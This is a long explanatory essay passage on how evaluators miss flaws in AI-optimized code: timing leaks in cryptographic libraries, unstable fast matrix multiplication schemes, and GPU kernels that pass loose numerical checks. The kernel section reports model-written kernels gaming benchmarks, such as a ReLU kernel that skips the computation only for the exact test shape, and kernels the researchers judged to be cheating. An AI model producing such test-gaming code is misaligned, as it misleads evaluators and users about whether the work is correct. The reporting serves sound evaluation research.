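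A single secret-dependent branch can leak an ML-KEM 512 key, even though a decapsulation takes more than 100,000 cycles. PQShield built a demonstration that recovers the key in under ten minutes on a laptop by timing whole decapsulations. The maintainers fixed the leak by moving the selection into a separate file, where Clang cannot infer that the mask has only two values.

A source review would have correctly approved this function, because the flaw exists only in some of the compiled programs. The compiled program therefore needs to be checked, and the result holds only until someone changes the compiler or its settings.

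### The same mistake again in ML-DSA

ML-DSA is a NIST standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. In January 2026, an entry in the public vulnerability list (CVE-2026-22705) described a timing leak in an ML-DSA library from RustCrypto, an open-source project. According to RustSec, which publishes security advisories for Rust packages, the signing code used a division instruction on numbers derived from the secret key. An analyzer that searches compiled code for variable-time instructions found the division. The maintainers replaced it with Barrett reduction, which computes the same result using multiplication.

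Tony Arcieri, one of the project's maintainers, wrote in Velvindron's mailing-list thread *ML-DSA implementation CVE CVE-2026-22705* (2026) that after KyberSlash the project had set up a lint, a simple static scanner, to flag divisions. The lint did not report this division. Arcieri suspected that exceptions in the project's settings had silenced it, but he had not yet confirmed this.

When others in the thread blamed the compiler, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda objected that the source contained a division and would have been variable-time in any language. His claim is slightly overstated, since many compilers would have replaced the division. But nothing required them to, so the line was safe only if the compiler happened to make that replacement.

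### What is known about generated cryptographic code

Studies of AI-written cryptographic code have mostly looked for mistakes other than secret-dependent timing. In *CIPHER*, Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 150 Python tasks, such as encrypting a message or checking a certificate. One wording of each task encouraged insecure code, one did not mention security, and one demanded good practice. The models wrote five programs for each wording, and GPT-4o checked every program for vulnerabilities. The share of programs with at least one ranged from 56% for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B to 89% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Asking for secure code lowered the average share only from 74.2% to 71.7%.

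These programs handle keys, passwords and tags, so their timing matters. One of the 58 vulnerability types is comparing secrets with an ordinary `==`, a one-line version of the early-exit function above. GPT-4o assigned this label by reading the source, which can reveal an early-exit comparison but not a branch that a compiler adds later. Manolov and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot capture flaws that only a side-channel measurement would reveal. The percentages cover all programs, working or not, so they can't be compared with the vulnerability rates for working code in the previous section.

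Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, asked three models for 240 Rust programs that encrypt and decrypt with one of two standard ciphers. Only 23.3% compiled. The team's analyzer found vulnerabilities in 57% of those, or about 32 programs, while the general-purpose scanner CodeQL raised only two warnings, both false. The models ran at a temperature of 0, which makes a model's repeated answers to the same prompt nearly identical, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of programs.

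The analyzer's nine rules cover mistakes such as writing keys into the source and reusing a nonce (a number that must be new for every message), but none of them concerns timing. The programs handle secret keys, but the models were told to call existing libraries for the ciphers, so much of the programs' timing behavior comes from code the models did not write.

The closest match to the generate-and-score loop is *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, in which Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to speed up calculations on encrypted data. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute with data it cannot read, but the computation runs thousands of times slower or worse. The evaluator required candidates to give correct results on test inputs and any change to the encryption parameters to preserve a standard level of security, such as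 128 bits. It scored candidates on latency. Within a day, the search cut the time of one core operation, bootstrapping, from 10 milliseconds to 4.

The evaluator measured how fast every candidate ran, but did not test whether its running time depended on a secret. Gorantala and colleagues name side-channel attacks as a danger of AI-written cryptography, and chose this application as a first case because the data is encrypted. The omission is defensible here because the parts that AlphaEvolve could change work on ciphertexts and do not include decryption, so their timing should reveal little beyond what is already visible to the server.

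A search over code that handles secrets would be risky with the same two gates and the same score. Suppose the evaluator times a tag comparison on random wrong tags. The early-exit version stops after 1.004 bytes on average, while the constant-time version always examines 16. Both return correct results, so a search that rewards low latency would pick the early-exit version, which leaks information through its timing.

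None of the three studies measured timing leakage, so they give no estimate of how often generated cryptographic code leaks secrets through its timing. The Kyber cases can't provide one either, because people wrote that code.

### Checks for timing leaks

The most direct check is to time the program. The tool dudect runs it on two classes of input, such as one fixed secret and many random ones, and uses a statistical test to check whether the timings differ. It needs no model of the attacker or the processor, so it can in principle detect any leak that shows up on the machine. But Brumley notes that a small leak may take millions of measurements to detect, and that the tool cannot show where a leak comes from. The choice of inputs also matters. The Raspberry Pi attack relied on a ciphertext built so that a single division revealed one number of the key. With ordinary ciphertexts, the times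 of 256 divisions would be mixed together.

Secret-tracking in Valgrind avoids the noise. It follows the secret through one run and reports each place where the secret could affect the trace, so it needs no second run for comparison. The test program can be short. For example, one in *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025) creates a key pair, labels the secret key, signs a random 33-byte message and removes the label. Valgrind works on the compiled program, so it can also catch branches the compiler added.

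Valgrind examines only the paths that run during the test, and only in the compiled version under test. Unpatched Valgrind still ignores divisions. In the ML-DSA thread, Valsorda described a variable-time remainder operation in BoringSSL, Google's cryptographic library, that regular ctgrind testing had not caught, possibly for this reason. Matthias Kannwischer, one of the discoverers of KyberSlash, wrote there that he runs the patched version on two libraries in 242 combinations of platform, compiler and settings.

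The tool also flags harmless code. Kyber generates some of its numbers by drawing candidates and rejecting unsuitable ones, and the rejection branch triggers a warning although it reveals nothing useful. The programmer can silence the warning by declaring the value public, but a mistaken declaration would also hide a real leak.

Static analysis can examine compiled code without running it, so it can cover paths that no test reaches. It found the ML-DSA flaw. Some analysts first use a decompiler to turn the compiled code into something closer to source code. Brumley reports that popular decompilers also simplify the code and may remove the branch the analyst is looking for. Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2026) modified one decompiler to preserve such leaks, which made a considerable difference on real vulnerabilities.

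Compilers could prevent some leaks. LLVM, the compiler framework behind both Clang and Rust, recently gained an operation that chooses between two values without a branch. Daniel Bernstein pointed out in the thread that the operation does not protect divisions or comparisons. An example published with the announcement uses the operation and then compares a secret with `==`, a comparison that a compiler may turn into variable-time code. As of January 2026, ordinary Rust programs could not yet use the operation.

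A proof can cover every input. A library for the programming language F\* defines secret integers as a separate type that does not allow division or use as an array index, so a program that divides a secret fails the type check. Some of Bernstein's co-authors discovered KyberSlash1 this way while verifying a Rust version of ML-KEM. They missed KyberSlash2 at first because they had labeled the recomputed ciphertext as public. A proof about source code also does not cover the compiled code. Jasmin, a language for cryptographic code, addresses this with a compiler that tracks which data is secret, which no mainstream compiler did as of January 2026.

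The table applies these checks to the two kinds of flaw.

| Check | Division on a secret (KyberSlash, ML-DSA) | Branch added by Clang |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs | misses it | misses it |
| Statistical timing test | finds it if the signal exceeds the noise | finds it if the signal exceeds the noise |
| Standard Valgrind | misses it | finds it in an affected program |
| Valgrind with the division patch | finds it in an affected program | finds it in an affected program |
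| Type check of the source | finds it if the labels are right | misses it |
| LLVM's branch-free selection | no protection | protects code that uses it |

All of these checks except the statistical test and the comparison of outputs need someone to specify which data is secret, and even experts disagree about that. A private key for the elliptic curve P-384 should fill exactly 48 bytes in its file, with leading zeros if necessary. Some software may drop the zeros. Brumley found that both OpenSSL and BoringSSL accept the shortened keys and load them faster, so the loading time reveals information about the length of the key.

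BoringSSL's policy is stricter than OpenSSL's because it does not exclude attackers who run code on the same machine. Yet in Brumley's measurements, one timing of BoringSSL revealed about 200 times as much about the key's length as one timing of OpenSSL. BoringSSL's developers acknowledged the leak but did not change the code, because they promise constant-time execution only for fixed-length inputs.

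Brumley counts this as another relaxed model that failed. He also asserts that every relaxation has eventually been exploited, but this example does not support that claim. Only about one key in 256 is short enough to lose a byte, an attacker can guess that a key is short without the leak, and Brumley knows of no attack that benefits from it. The developers' decision looks reasonable, though Brumley's experimental patch made the leak about 10,000 times harder to exploit without rejecting any keys.

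## Matrix multiplication algorithms scored by number of multiplications, not rounding error

Most of the evaluators described so far run a program on a sample of inputs, so the program may still fail on an untested one. Matrix multiplication algorithms allow a stronger check, because a computer can use a finite amount of algebra to confirm that an algorithm is correct for every input. It can then count the multiplications the algorithm uses. AI systems have broken several records under this kind of evaluation. But the algebra assumes exact numbers, while most software multiplies matrices with rounded ones, so the evaluation doesn't measure rounding error.

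### Seven products instead of eight

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To find the entry in row *i* and column *j* of the product *C* = *AB*, the ordinary method multiplies each number in row *i* of *A* by the matching number in column *j* of *B* and adds the results. For 2 × 2 matrices, each of the four entries takes two multiplications (c11 = a11b11 + a12b21, for example), so the total is eight. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

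```
p1 = a11 (b12 − b22)
p2 = (a11 + a12) b22
p3 = (a21 + a22) b11
p4 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)
p5 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
p6 = a22 (b21 − b11)
p7 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12)

c11 = p5 + p4 − p2 + p6      c12 = p1 + p2
c21 = p3 + p6                c22 = p5 + p7 + p1 − p3
```

This takes 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so it isn't worthwhile for a single pair of 2 × 2 matrices. It helps when each letter stands for a block of numbers. Two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices can each be split into four 512 × 512 blocks. Each of the seven products then multiplies two 512 × 512 matrices, which can be split again. After ten levels the blocks are single numbers, and the total is 7¹⁰, or about 282 million multiplications, compared with 1.07 billion for the ordinary method. For *n* × *n* matrices, the number of multiplications grows like *n*^2.807 (the exponent is log₂ 7) instead of *n*³.

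An algorithm of this form, usually called a scheme, is a list of coefficients that specify which entries of *A* and *B* to combine before each multiplication and which products to combine afterward. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (Perminov, 2026) states the conditions for a correct scheme, known as the Brent equations. There is one equation for each choice of an entry of *A*, an entry of *B* and an entry of *C*. It requires the coefficients of the term formed by multiplying the *A* and *B* entries to add up to 1 if that term belongs in the *C* entry, and to 0 otherwise. For example, a11b22 does not belong in c12. It appears once with a minus sign, through p1, and once with a plus sign, through p2, so its coefficients add up to 0 and the equation holds.

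A 2 × 2 scheme has 64 such equations and a 4 × 4 scheme has 4,096, and a computer can check either set almost instantly. The equations make an excellent pass/fail test, and the number of products is a natural objective to minimize.

### Records that depend on the number system

Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications by the ordinary method and 49 by two levels of Strassen's scheme. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaTensor treated the search as a single-player game in which each move adds a product. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026), the main goal of AlphaTensor's reward was to reduce the number of multiplications.

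Strassen's scheme illustrates this restriction. If every minus sign becomes a plus, c12 turns into a11b12 + 2a11b22 + a12b22. Modulo 2, the middle term vanishes, and all 64 equations still hold. With ordinary numbers, the altered scheme gives c12 = 4 instead of 2 when both matrices are filled with 1s.

Some schemes of this kind can be repaired. Perminov's software uses Hensel lifting, which adjusts the coefficients until the equations hold modulo 4, then 8, then 16. After each step, the software tries to recover ordinary integers or fractions. This could restore the minus signs in the altered Strassen scheme. But lifting can fail, and AlphaTensor's 47-product result is still limited to modulo-2 arithmetic. That arithmetic is used in coding theory and cryptography, for example, but most scientific and engineering software works with ordinary numbers.

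In 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve found a 48-product scheme for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. The scheme also works for real matrices, but the products are still complex, and one complex multiplication normally takes three or four real ones. Multiplying one pair of real 4 × 4 matrices this way could therefore take 144 or more real multiplications, over twice as many as the ordinary method.

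Later work removed the complex coefficients. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (Andreini, Bernardi and colleagues, 2026) recovered real solutions by starting from slightly altered copies of a known 48-product scheme, but its search never reached one from a random start. Perminov reduced the number of multiplications for 79 other combinations of matrix sizes. One of the new schemes multiplies a 4 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 10 matrix with 115 products, which gives an exponent of 2.805, slightly lower than Strassen's.

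The count also leaves out the work done between multiplications. Perminov notes that AI-discovered schemes often have large integers, fractions or complex numbers as coefficients, which slow down hardware, and finds versions of 93 known schemes that use only −1, 0 and 1. The number of additions can also vary widely. In *Towards automated generation of fast and accurate algorithms for recursive matrix multiplication*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) cut the additions in one 26-product scheme from 189 to 97 by reusing intermediate sums.

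### How rounding errors grow

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common double-precision format keeps about 16, and each operation rounds its result with a relative error of at most ε, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. The less an algorithm magnifies these errors, the greater its *numerical stability*.

Strassen's scheme can magnify them a great deal. Let *A* be the identity matrix (a11 = a22 = 1, with zeros elsewhere), which should leave any matrix unchanged. Let *B* have b11 = 1, b22 = 10¹⁷ and zeros elsewhere. The correct c11 is 1. But the sum b11 + b22 needs 18 digits, so the computer rounds it to 10¹⁷ and loses the 1. In double precision, the formula for c11 then gives

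2 × 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ − 1 = −1.

The ordinary method computes 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 and gets 1. Strassen's scheme satisfies every Brent equation but returns a negative number because of rounding error.

An error of 2 is tiny next to the largest entry, 10¹⁷, and the usual guarantee for fast schemes makes exactly that comparison. If ‖*A*‖ is the size of the largest entry in *A*, then

largest error ≤ *f*(*n*) ‖*A*‖ ‖*B*‖ ε,

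apart from terms in ε² that are small enough to ignore. For the ordinary method, *f*(*n*) is *n*². For a recursive 2 × 2 scheme, *f*(*n*) is O(*n*^(log₂ γ)), where γ is the *growth factor*. Richard Brent worked this out for Strassen's scheme in 1970 and found γ = 12.

The 12 comes from Strassen's formulas. Suppose no entry of *A* or *B* exceeds 1 in absolute value. Then c11 cannot exceed 2, but Strassen's formula builds it from p5 and p4, which can each reach 4, and p2 and p6, which can each reach 2, for a total of 12. The total for c22 is also 12, and the other two entries have smaller totals. Errors in the products can grow by this factor at every level of recursion, so ten levels can multiply them by 12¹⁰.

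For *n* = 1,024, 12¹⁰ is about 62 billion, while *n*² is about 1.05 million. The full bound also has a constant, and Dumas and colleagues give a formula that covers it, including the case where the recursion stops early and the ordinary method handles the remaining blocks. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, it gives these values:

| Levels of Strassen's scheme | Multiplications, compared with the ordinary method | *f*(1,024) | *f* compared with the ordinary method |
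|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.05 million | 1 |
| 1 | 87.5% | 3.19 million | 3 |
| 2 | 76.6% | 9.78 million | 9 |
| 3 | 67.0% | 30.4 million | 29 |
| 10 | 26.3% | 656 billion | 626,000 |

With entries no larger than 1 and double precision, the ordinary method guarantees an error below about 10⁻¹⁰, and ten levels of Strassen's scheme guarantee one below about 7 × 10⁻⁵. In single precision, which keeps about seven digits, the ten-level bound is about 39,000, which is uninformative because no entry of the product can be larger than 1,024. Fast programs stop after a few levels because the ordinary method is quicker on small blocks, and this also keeps the error bound close to the ordinary method's.

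These are worst-case figures, and actual errors are usually far smaller. The test programs in *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS* (Demmel, Henry and colleagues, 2026) include a plain version of Strassen's algorithm that recurses down to 2 × 2 blocks.

When the entries had similar sizes, its measured errors stayed within the strict limit that applies to the ordinary method, though they were well above those of standard libraries. When the entries ranged from 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ to 2⁵⁰⁰, the errors exceeded that limit by a factor of more than 10²⁸⁰. An accuracy test using only random matrices with entries of similar size could easily have missed the problem.

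### Same count, different accuracy

Shmuel Winograd's variant of Strassen's scheme also uses seven multiplications but needs 15 additions instead of 18. Its growth factor is 18, so after ten levels of recursion its worst-case error grows about 58 times as much as Strassen's. On the random matrices that Dumas and colleagues tried, its errors were roughly ten times as large. A search that used the number of additions to break ties would choose Winograd's scheme and lose accuracy.

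Other variants come from the identity (*AV*)(*V*⁻¹*B*) = *AB*, which holds for any invertible matrix *V*. Applying Strassen's scheme to *AV* and *V*⁻¹*B* and then collecting terms gives another seven-product scheme for *AB*. Two more matrices can transform the rows of *A* and the columns of *B* in the same way, as long as the scheme undoes the change at the end. Hans de Groote proved in 1978 that these transformations turn Strassen's scheme into every other seven-product scheme for 2 × 2 matrices. All these schemes use the same number of multiplications, but their growth factors differ.

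Dumas and colleagues searched the seven-product schemes for the most accurate one. Earlier analyses measured a matrix by its largest entry, and by that measure nobody had improved on Strassen's growth factor of 12. Dumas and colleagues used the Frobenius norm instead, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With this norm, Strassen's scheme has a growth factor of 14.83, and they reduced it to 12.07 by numerical optimization. They also proved that no seven-product scheme can go below 11.75, so any further reduction is at most 2.6%. The ordinary method's growth factor is 8.

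On random matrices, the new variant's largest errors were about a tenth of Strassen's and close to those of the ordinary method. On matrices chosen to be numerically difficult, the ordinary method was more accurate by a clearer margin. By the older, largest-entry measure, the new variant has a growth factor of 17.48, worse than Strassen's 12. An evaluator using that measure would have rejected the new variant, even though it was more accurate than Strassen's in practice.

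The variant has awkward coefficients, such as √3/2, and needs 24 additions and 12 multiplications or divisions by constants at each level. Dumas and colleagues reduced this overhead by transforming the input matrices once at the start, running a simpler recursion with 12 additions per level, and transforming the result back. Measured accuracy hardly changed, but the proven bound on it became much weaker. They have not yet compared their method's running time with that of the best existing software.

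Rescaling can improve larger schemes even more. Smirnov's scheme multiplies a 3 × 3 matrix by a 3 × 6 matrix with 40 products. Dumas and colleagues lowered its Frobenius-based growth factor from 395 to 104 just by rescaling six columns by ¼ or 2 and building the correction into the scheme. The scheme's measured errors fell close to those of the ordinary method.

Searching for schemes with fewer multiplications can also drive up the growth factor. For 3 × 3 matrices, the best known scheme uses 23 multiplications, and the proven minimum is only 19. Andreini and colleagues looked for shorter schemes by training a network whose weights serve as a scheme's coefficients. With 23 multiplications, the mismatch with exact multiplication fell to 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, about the limit of double precision, at a growth factor of about 76. With 22, the mismatch kept shrinking only as the growth factor rose. It reached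 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ at a growth factor of about 630,000, with enormous terms that almost cancelled.

An exact 22-product scheme could still exist, since the search followed only one path. The approximation would fail a check against the Brent equations but pass a numerical comparison with a loose enough tolerance.

### Grading the accuracy of libraries

Most scientific software leaves matrix multiplication to a library that follows a standard interface called the BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms). Chips built for machine learning are very fast at low precision, so vendors now combine several low-precision calculations to imitate a high-precision one. Their code is often secret, and users cannot analyze its errors for themselves. Demmel and colleagues proposed in September 2026 that libraries receive one of three grades, according to the error they allow in each entry of *C*. In every case,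 the limit is *f*(*n*)ε multiplied by a measure of size:

- **A:** the value the entry would have if every number in *A* and *B* were positive.
- **B:** the largest number in the relevant row of *A* times the largest in the relevant column of *B*.
- **C:** the largest number anywhere in *A* times the largest anywhere in *B*.

In the identity-matrix example, an error of 2 in c11 is far too large under grades A and B, where the measure of size is 1, but acceptable under grade C, where it is 10¹⁷. Strassen's scheme therefore gets grade C. Rescaling the rows of *A* and the columns of *B* beforehand can raise it to grade B for little extra work, but it cannot reach grade A. Webb Miller proved in 1975 that any algorithm with grade A's guarantee needs on the order of *n*³ operations, so no search will find a fast one.

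The grade affects calculations that rely on the library, such as Cholesky factorization, a standard way to solve certain systems of equations. Demmel and colleagues proved that a common version of it keeps its stronger accuracy guarantee if the library's grade is A or B. Under that guarantee, every component of a solution can be accurate even when some unknowns are enormous and others tiny, perhaps because they are in different units. With a C, only a weaker guarantee holds, and the small unknowns may be wrong.

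Demmel and colleagues designed their tests to resist cheating, partly because of a recent contest to write the fastest code for QR decomposition, another matrix calculation. The contest drew 15,000 submissions. One successful entrant admitted to having read neither the problem specification nor the submitted code, which a language model had written. Some of the leading programs crashed on matrix sizes that the contest did not test.

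One proposed test places zeros so that certain entries of *C* must be exactly 0. The ordinary method only adds zeros there, while Strassen's scheme has to cancel larger numbers exactly. On 32 × 32 matrices, Strassen's scheme got 15 of 16 such entries wrong. At a talk, an audience member pointed out that a program could cheat by replacing all very small results with 0. In response, the team made some of the correct answers tiny but nonzero, and a version of Strassen's algorithm that used this trick failed on 8 of the 16.

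Five production libraries, including Intel's oneMKL and NVIDIA's cuBLAS, earned an A at every size and range of values tested. cuBLAS earned its A even with its low-precision method switched on, because it detects inputs with too wide a range and switches back to standard arithmetic. Two research programs that emulate high precision earned a B. The tests can rule out a grade but cannot prove that a program deserves it, and the results apply only to the sizes and hardware tested.

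### Schemes sought as mathematics

Researchers sought many of the record-breaking schemes as mathematics, where the only requirement is exactness, so it would be unfair to fault those schemes for their rounding errors. For example, floating-point arithmetic has no bearing on whether 22 multiplications are enough to multiply two 3 × 3 matrices.

The same is true of research on the matrix multiplication exponent, ω, which describes how fast the number of operations must grow for very large matrices. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) lowered the best upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Any valid solution to a certain optimization problem proves an upper bound, and they solved a version with about 7 million parameters. AlphaEvolve's changes to their optimization program produced about 40%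 of the improvement. They then rigorously certified the solution, so the theorem does not depend on how accurately the program ran.

Dumas and colleagues cite a 2007 proof that all fast matrix multiplication algorithms satisfy an error bound based on the sizes of the whole matrices, which is the kind of bound grade C requires. A scheme that passes the algebraic check therefore cannot be arbitrarily unstable by that standard, though the bound may be very loose.

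This defense is weaker when a low count is given as a reason to expect better software. Perminov, for example, describes small schemes as having direct practical applications. For those uses, an evaluator could report a growth factor next to the number of products with almost no extra computation, because both come from the same list of coefficients. Its designer would still have to choose a norm, and the two norms discussed here rank Strassen's scheme and the variant with the lower Frobenius-based growth factor, first published in 2024, in opposite orders.

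## GPU programs accepted by a loose numerical comparison

Algebra can verify a matrix multiplication scheme without accounting for rounding, but an evaluator that runs a finished program has to allow for it. Two correct programs that add the same numbers in different orders often give slightly different results, so the evaluator accepts any output close enough to a reference. If the allowed difference is too large, or the test inputs are too easy, wrong programs also pass.

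GPU kernels are usually tested with a loose numerical comparison. A graphics processing unit (GPU) runs thousands of small tasks, or threads, at once. A *kernel* is a function that all these threads run, each on its own part of the data, for example to multiply two matrices. AI models spend most of their running time in kernels, so a faster kernel saves money.

### How KernelBench scores a kernel

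Much of the work on AI-written kernels builds on *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 250 tasks. Each task gives a language model a working program written with PyTorch, a widely used AI library, to replace with a faster one. The evaluator runs both programs on five random inputs, all with the same shape (the dimensions of the data) and number format, and compares their outputs. It also times both programs over 100 runs, but counts the speedup only if the outputs match.

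The comparison accepts a number *x* from the kernel in place of the reference's number *y* if

|*x* − *y*| ≤ atol + rtol × |*y*|.

The relative tolerance, rtol, allows larger errors in larger numbers. The absolute tolerance, atol, allows the same error whatever the size of *y*. It is included because a relative tolerance alone would require an exact match wherever *y* is 0. With both set to 0.01, *x* can differ from a correct value of 100 by up to 1.01, or about 1%, but it can differ from a correct value of 0.001 by up to 0.01001, which is about ten times that value.

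Ouyang and colleagues checked whether five inputs are enough by testing 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each. All 50 kernels that passed on five inputs passed on all 100, and the 19 that gave wrong values failed every time. That is good evidence that more inputs of the same kind would add little, but the test did not cover other shapes or ranges of values.

### When zeros pass

If a kernel outputs only zeros, *x* is 0 and the rule becomes |*y*| ≤ atol + rtol × |*y*|. The kernel therefore passes if every correct value *y* has a magnitude no larger than the absolute tolerance, atol.

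One KernelBench task computes softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 entries, so the correct values average about 0.0000025, and the largest is about 0.000004. An output of all zeros is therefore within KernelBench's absolute tolerance, which is 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports that all-zero outputs were within tolerance on 2 of 60 tasks with 32-bit numbers and on 4 of 60 with bf16, a 16-bit format.

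Two generated softmax kernels had already passed a loose numerical comparison despite being wrong. One wrote only 0.3% of its output and had a measured speedup of 283 times, which made Agarwal and colleagues suspicious because no real softmax could run that fast. The other applied softmax to chunks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. Its speedup of 1.74 times was believable, and the team treated it as their best result for two days.

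They now measure the error relative to the size of the whole output, so an all-zero answer has an error of 100% at any scale. They also check properties that any correct answer must have, such as softmax rows adding up to 1. Even so, the first draft of their own benchmark included a task whose largest correct value was 0.0125, barely above the tolerance.

### Bugs that appear only at some shapes

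Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested the usual check, which uses one shape and a fixed tolerance, on 24 kernels. Fifteen were correct, and Sarkar put a bug modeled on known language-model mistakes into each of the other nine. The check accepted all nine buggy kernels.

One bug was in a softmax kernel. GPUs process data in blocks, and a row may not fill its last block. Suppose a block holds four numbers and a row has three. The kernel should fill the spare place with −∞, whose exponential is 0, so that it adds nothing to the total. The buggy kernel filled it with 0, whose exponential is 1. For a row of three zeros, it would return ¼ for each entry instead of ⅓. A row of 256 numbers fills its blocks completely, so the bug has no effect.

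Sarkar's alternative is fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs. The inputs varied in shape, and the possible sizes deliberately included awkward ones such as 3 and 1,025. Sarkar compared the outputs with a reference computed in 64-bit arithmetic, using a separate tolerance for each kind of operation. With 30 runs per kernel and number format, this check rejected all nine buggy kernels and accepted all 15 correct ones. The softmax bug showed up in 13 of 30 runs, but in none of the 10 runs that used only regular sizes.

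The experiment can't show how often language models make these mistakes, because Sarkar chose the bugs. It probably also exaggerates how many of these bugs KernelBench would miss. One buggy kernel left out a factor of ½ in GELU, a function common in language models, so it returned twice the correct value. For an input of 1, that is about 1.68 instead of 0.84, far outside KernelBench's tolerance. The usual check in this experiment must have been looser, or its inputs must have been very small.

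### Same shapes, different values

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, changed the input values but kept the shapes, because a fast kernel may legitimately be built for one shape. They tested each kernel on the original inputs and on hidden copies multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. KernelBench's standard inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the copy multiplied by −1 was often the first to test a kernel on negative numbers. It caught more failures than any of the others.

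One of them was GPT-5.5's kernel for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest alone. If the input had exactly the dimensions used in the test, the kernel returned it unchanged. Otherwise, it did the real calculation. It passed KernelBench with a 374x speedup. Fuzzing the shapes would not have caught it, because other shapes trigger the real calculation. Likewise, the hidden inputs would miss the softmax bug in any task whose rows fill their blocks.

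Testing on a narrow range of inputs may also let honest mistakes pass. In *RESOLVE*, Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write kernels for 100 KernelBench tasks, retrying until each one passed the benchmark's tests. Two of the accepted kernels did nothing. They probably passed because the functions they were meant to compute, ELU and hardtanh, leave numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged.

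Under the stricter evaluation, the average speedup of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 to 0.88, making them slower than PyTorch on average. Wrong kernels explain only part of the drop. Zhang and colleagues also made the PyTorch baseline faster by switching on TF32, a slightly less precise mode for matrix multiplication that users can enable with one line of code. On tasks with a single operation, the hidden inputs lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster baseline lowered it further to 0.90. On tasks that chain several operations, the faster baseline alone lowered it from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs lowered it by only another 0.03.

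Some wrong kernels passed even this evaluation. One task multiplies a table of 32,768 × 32,768 predictions by a list of targets, each 1 or −1, and returns a single average. A kernel written by the model Kimi K2.6 matched the targets to the rows instead of the columns. Because the average covers about a billion random entries, the wrong pairing gives almost the same number as the right one. Comparing the values before averaging them would have exposed the error.

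Zhang and colleagues had two language models read all 453 kernels that passed and still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and the team judged four of these to be cheating. The number of wrong kernels is uncertain. One of the four stops computing a running product once it reaches 0, which is correct unless an infinite or undefined value comes later. The team also describes eight more kernels, each flagged by only one model, as incorrect simplifications whose outputs happened to stay within tolerance.

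### A variance formula that loses the variance

Many AI models repeatedly normalize their data by subtracting the mean of a group of numbers and dividing by the standard deviation. The kernel therefore needs the variance. The safe method first computes the mean and then averages the squared distances from it. A faster method reads the data only once and uses the formula

variance = (average of the squares) − (square of the average).

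The two methods give the same result in exact arithmetic. GPT-5.5 used the faster one in a kernel that Zhang and colleagues examined. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but reached 0.236 when they multiplied those inputs by 3.

The formula fails, for example, on the numbers 9,999 and 10,001, whose mean is 10,000 and variance is 1. Their squares are 99,980,001 and 100,020,001. Near 10⁸, neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so the computer rounds the squares to 99,980,000 and 100,020,000. The average of these rounded squares is 10⁸, which is also the square of the mean, so the computed variance is 0.

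Other numbers of this size also give a wrong variance, because both terms are multiples of 8 and their difference can be 0, 8 or −8, but not the correct value of 1. Kernels usually add a small constant such as 0.00001 to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. When the computed variance is 0, the kernel divides by the square root of that constant, and the results are 316 times too large. The safe method subtracts the mean first, which leaves −1 and 1 and gives the correct variance.

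The problem would never show up with inputs centered on zero. For −1 and 1, the average of the squares is 1 and the square of the average is 0, so the faster formula gives exactly 1. Random test data often has a mean of zero or close to it.

Multiplying the inputs by a constant is also unreliable as a test, because it scales the mean and the spread by the same factor. It worked on GPT-5.5's kernel, perhaps because that kernel applies a nonlinear function and adds fixed numbers before normalizing, which can change the ratio of mean to spread. The direct test is to add a large constant to every input.

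### Why no single tolerance works

A tighter tolerance would reject more wrong kernels, but it would also reject correct ones, because the result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 10⁸ + 3 + 3 from left to right gives 10⁸, since each sum rounds back down. Adding the two 3s first gives 10⁸ + 6, which rounds to 10⁸ + 8. Neither result is exact, and both orders are legitimate. A kernel that splits a long sum among thousands of threads will rarely add the numbers in the same order as the reference.

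When Zhang and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. They attribute the drop to ordinary rounding in long sums, which they estimate can cause errors of up to 0.0006. The average speedup of the accepted kernels rose from 0.90 to 1.25 because the tighter rule removed mostly slow ones.

*Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) found mistakes in both directions in widely used libraries. One test in Liger-Kernel, a collection of kernels for training language models, has an absolute tolerance of 10,000. A test in vLLM, which runs language models, set its absolute and relative tolerances to 0.5 and compared only a small part of the output, so it missed a bug that corrupted results.

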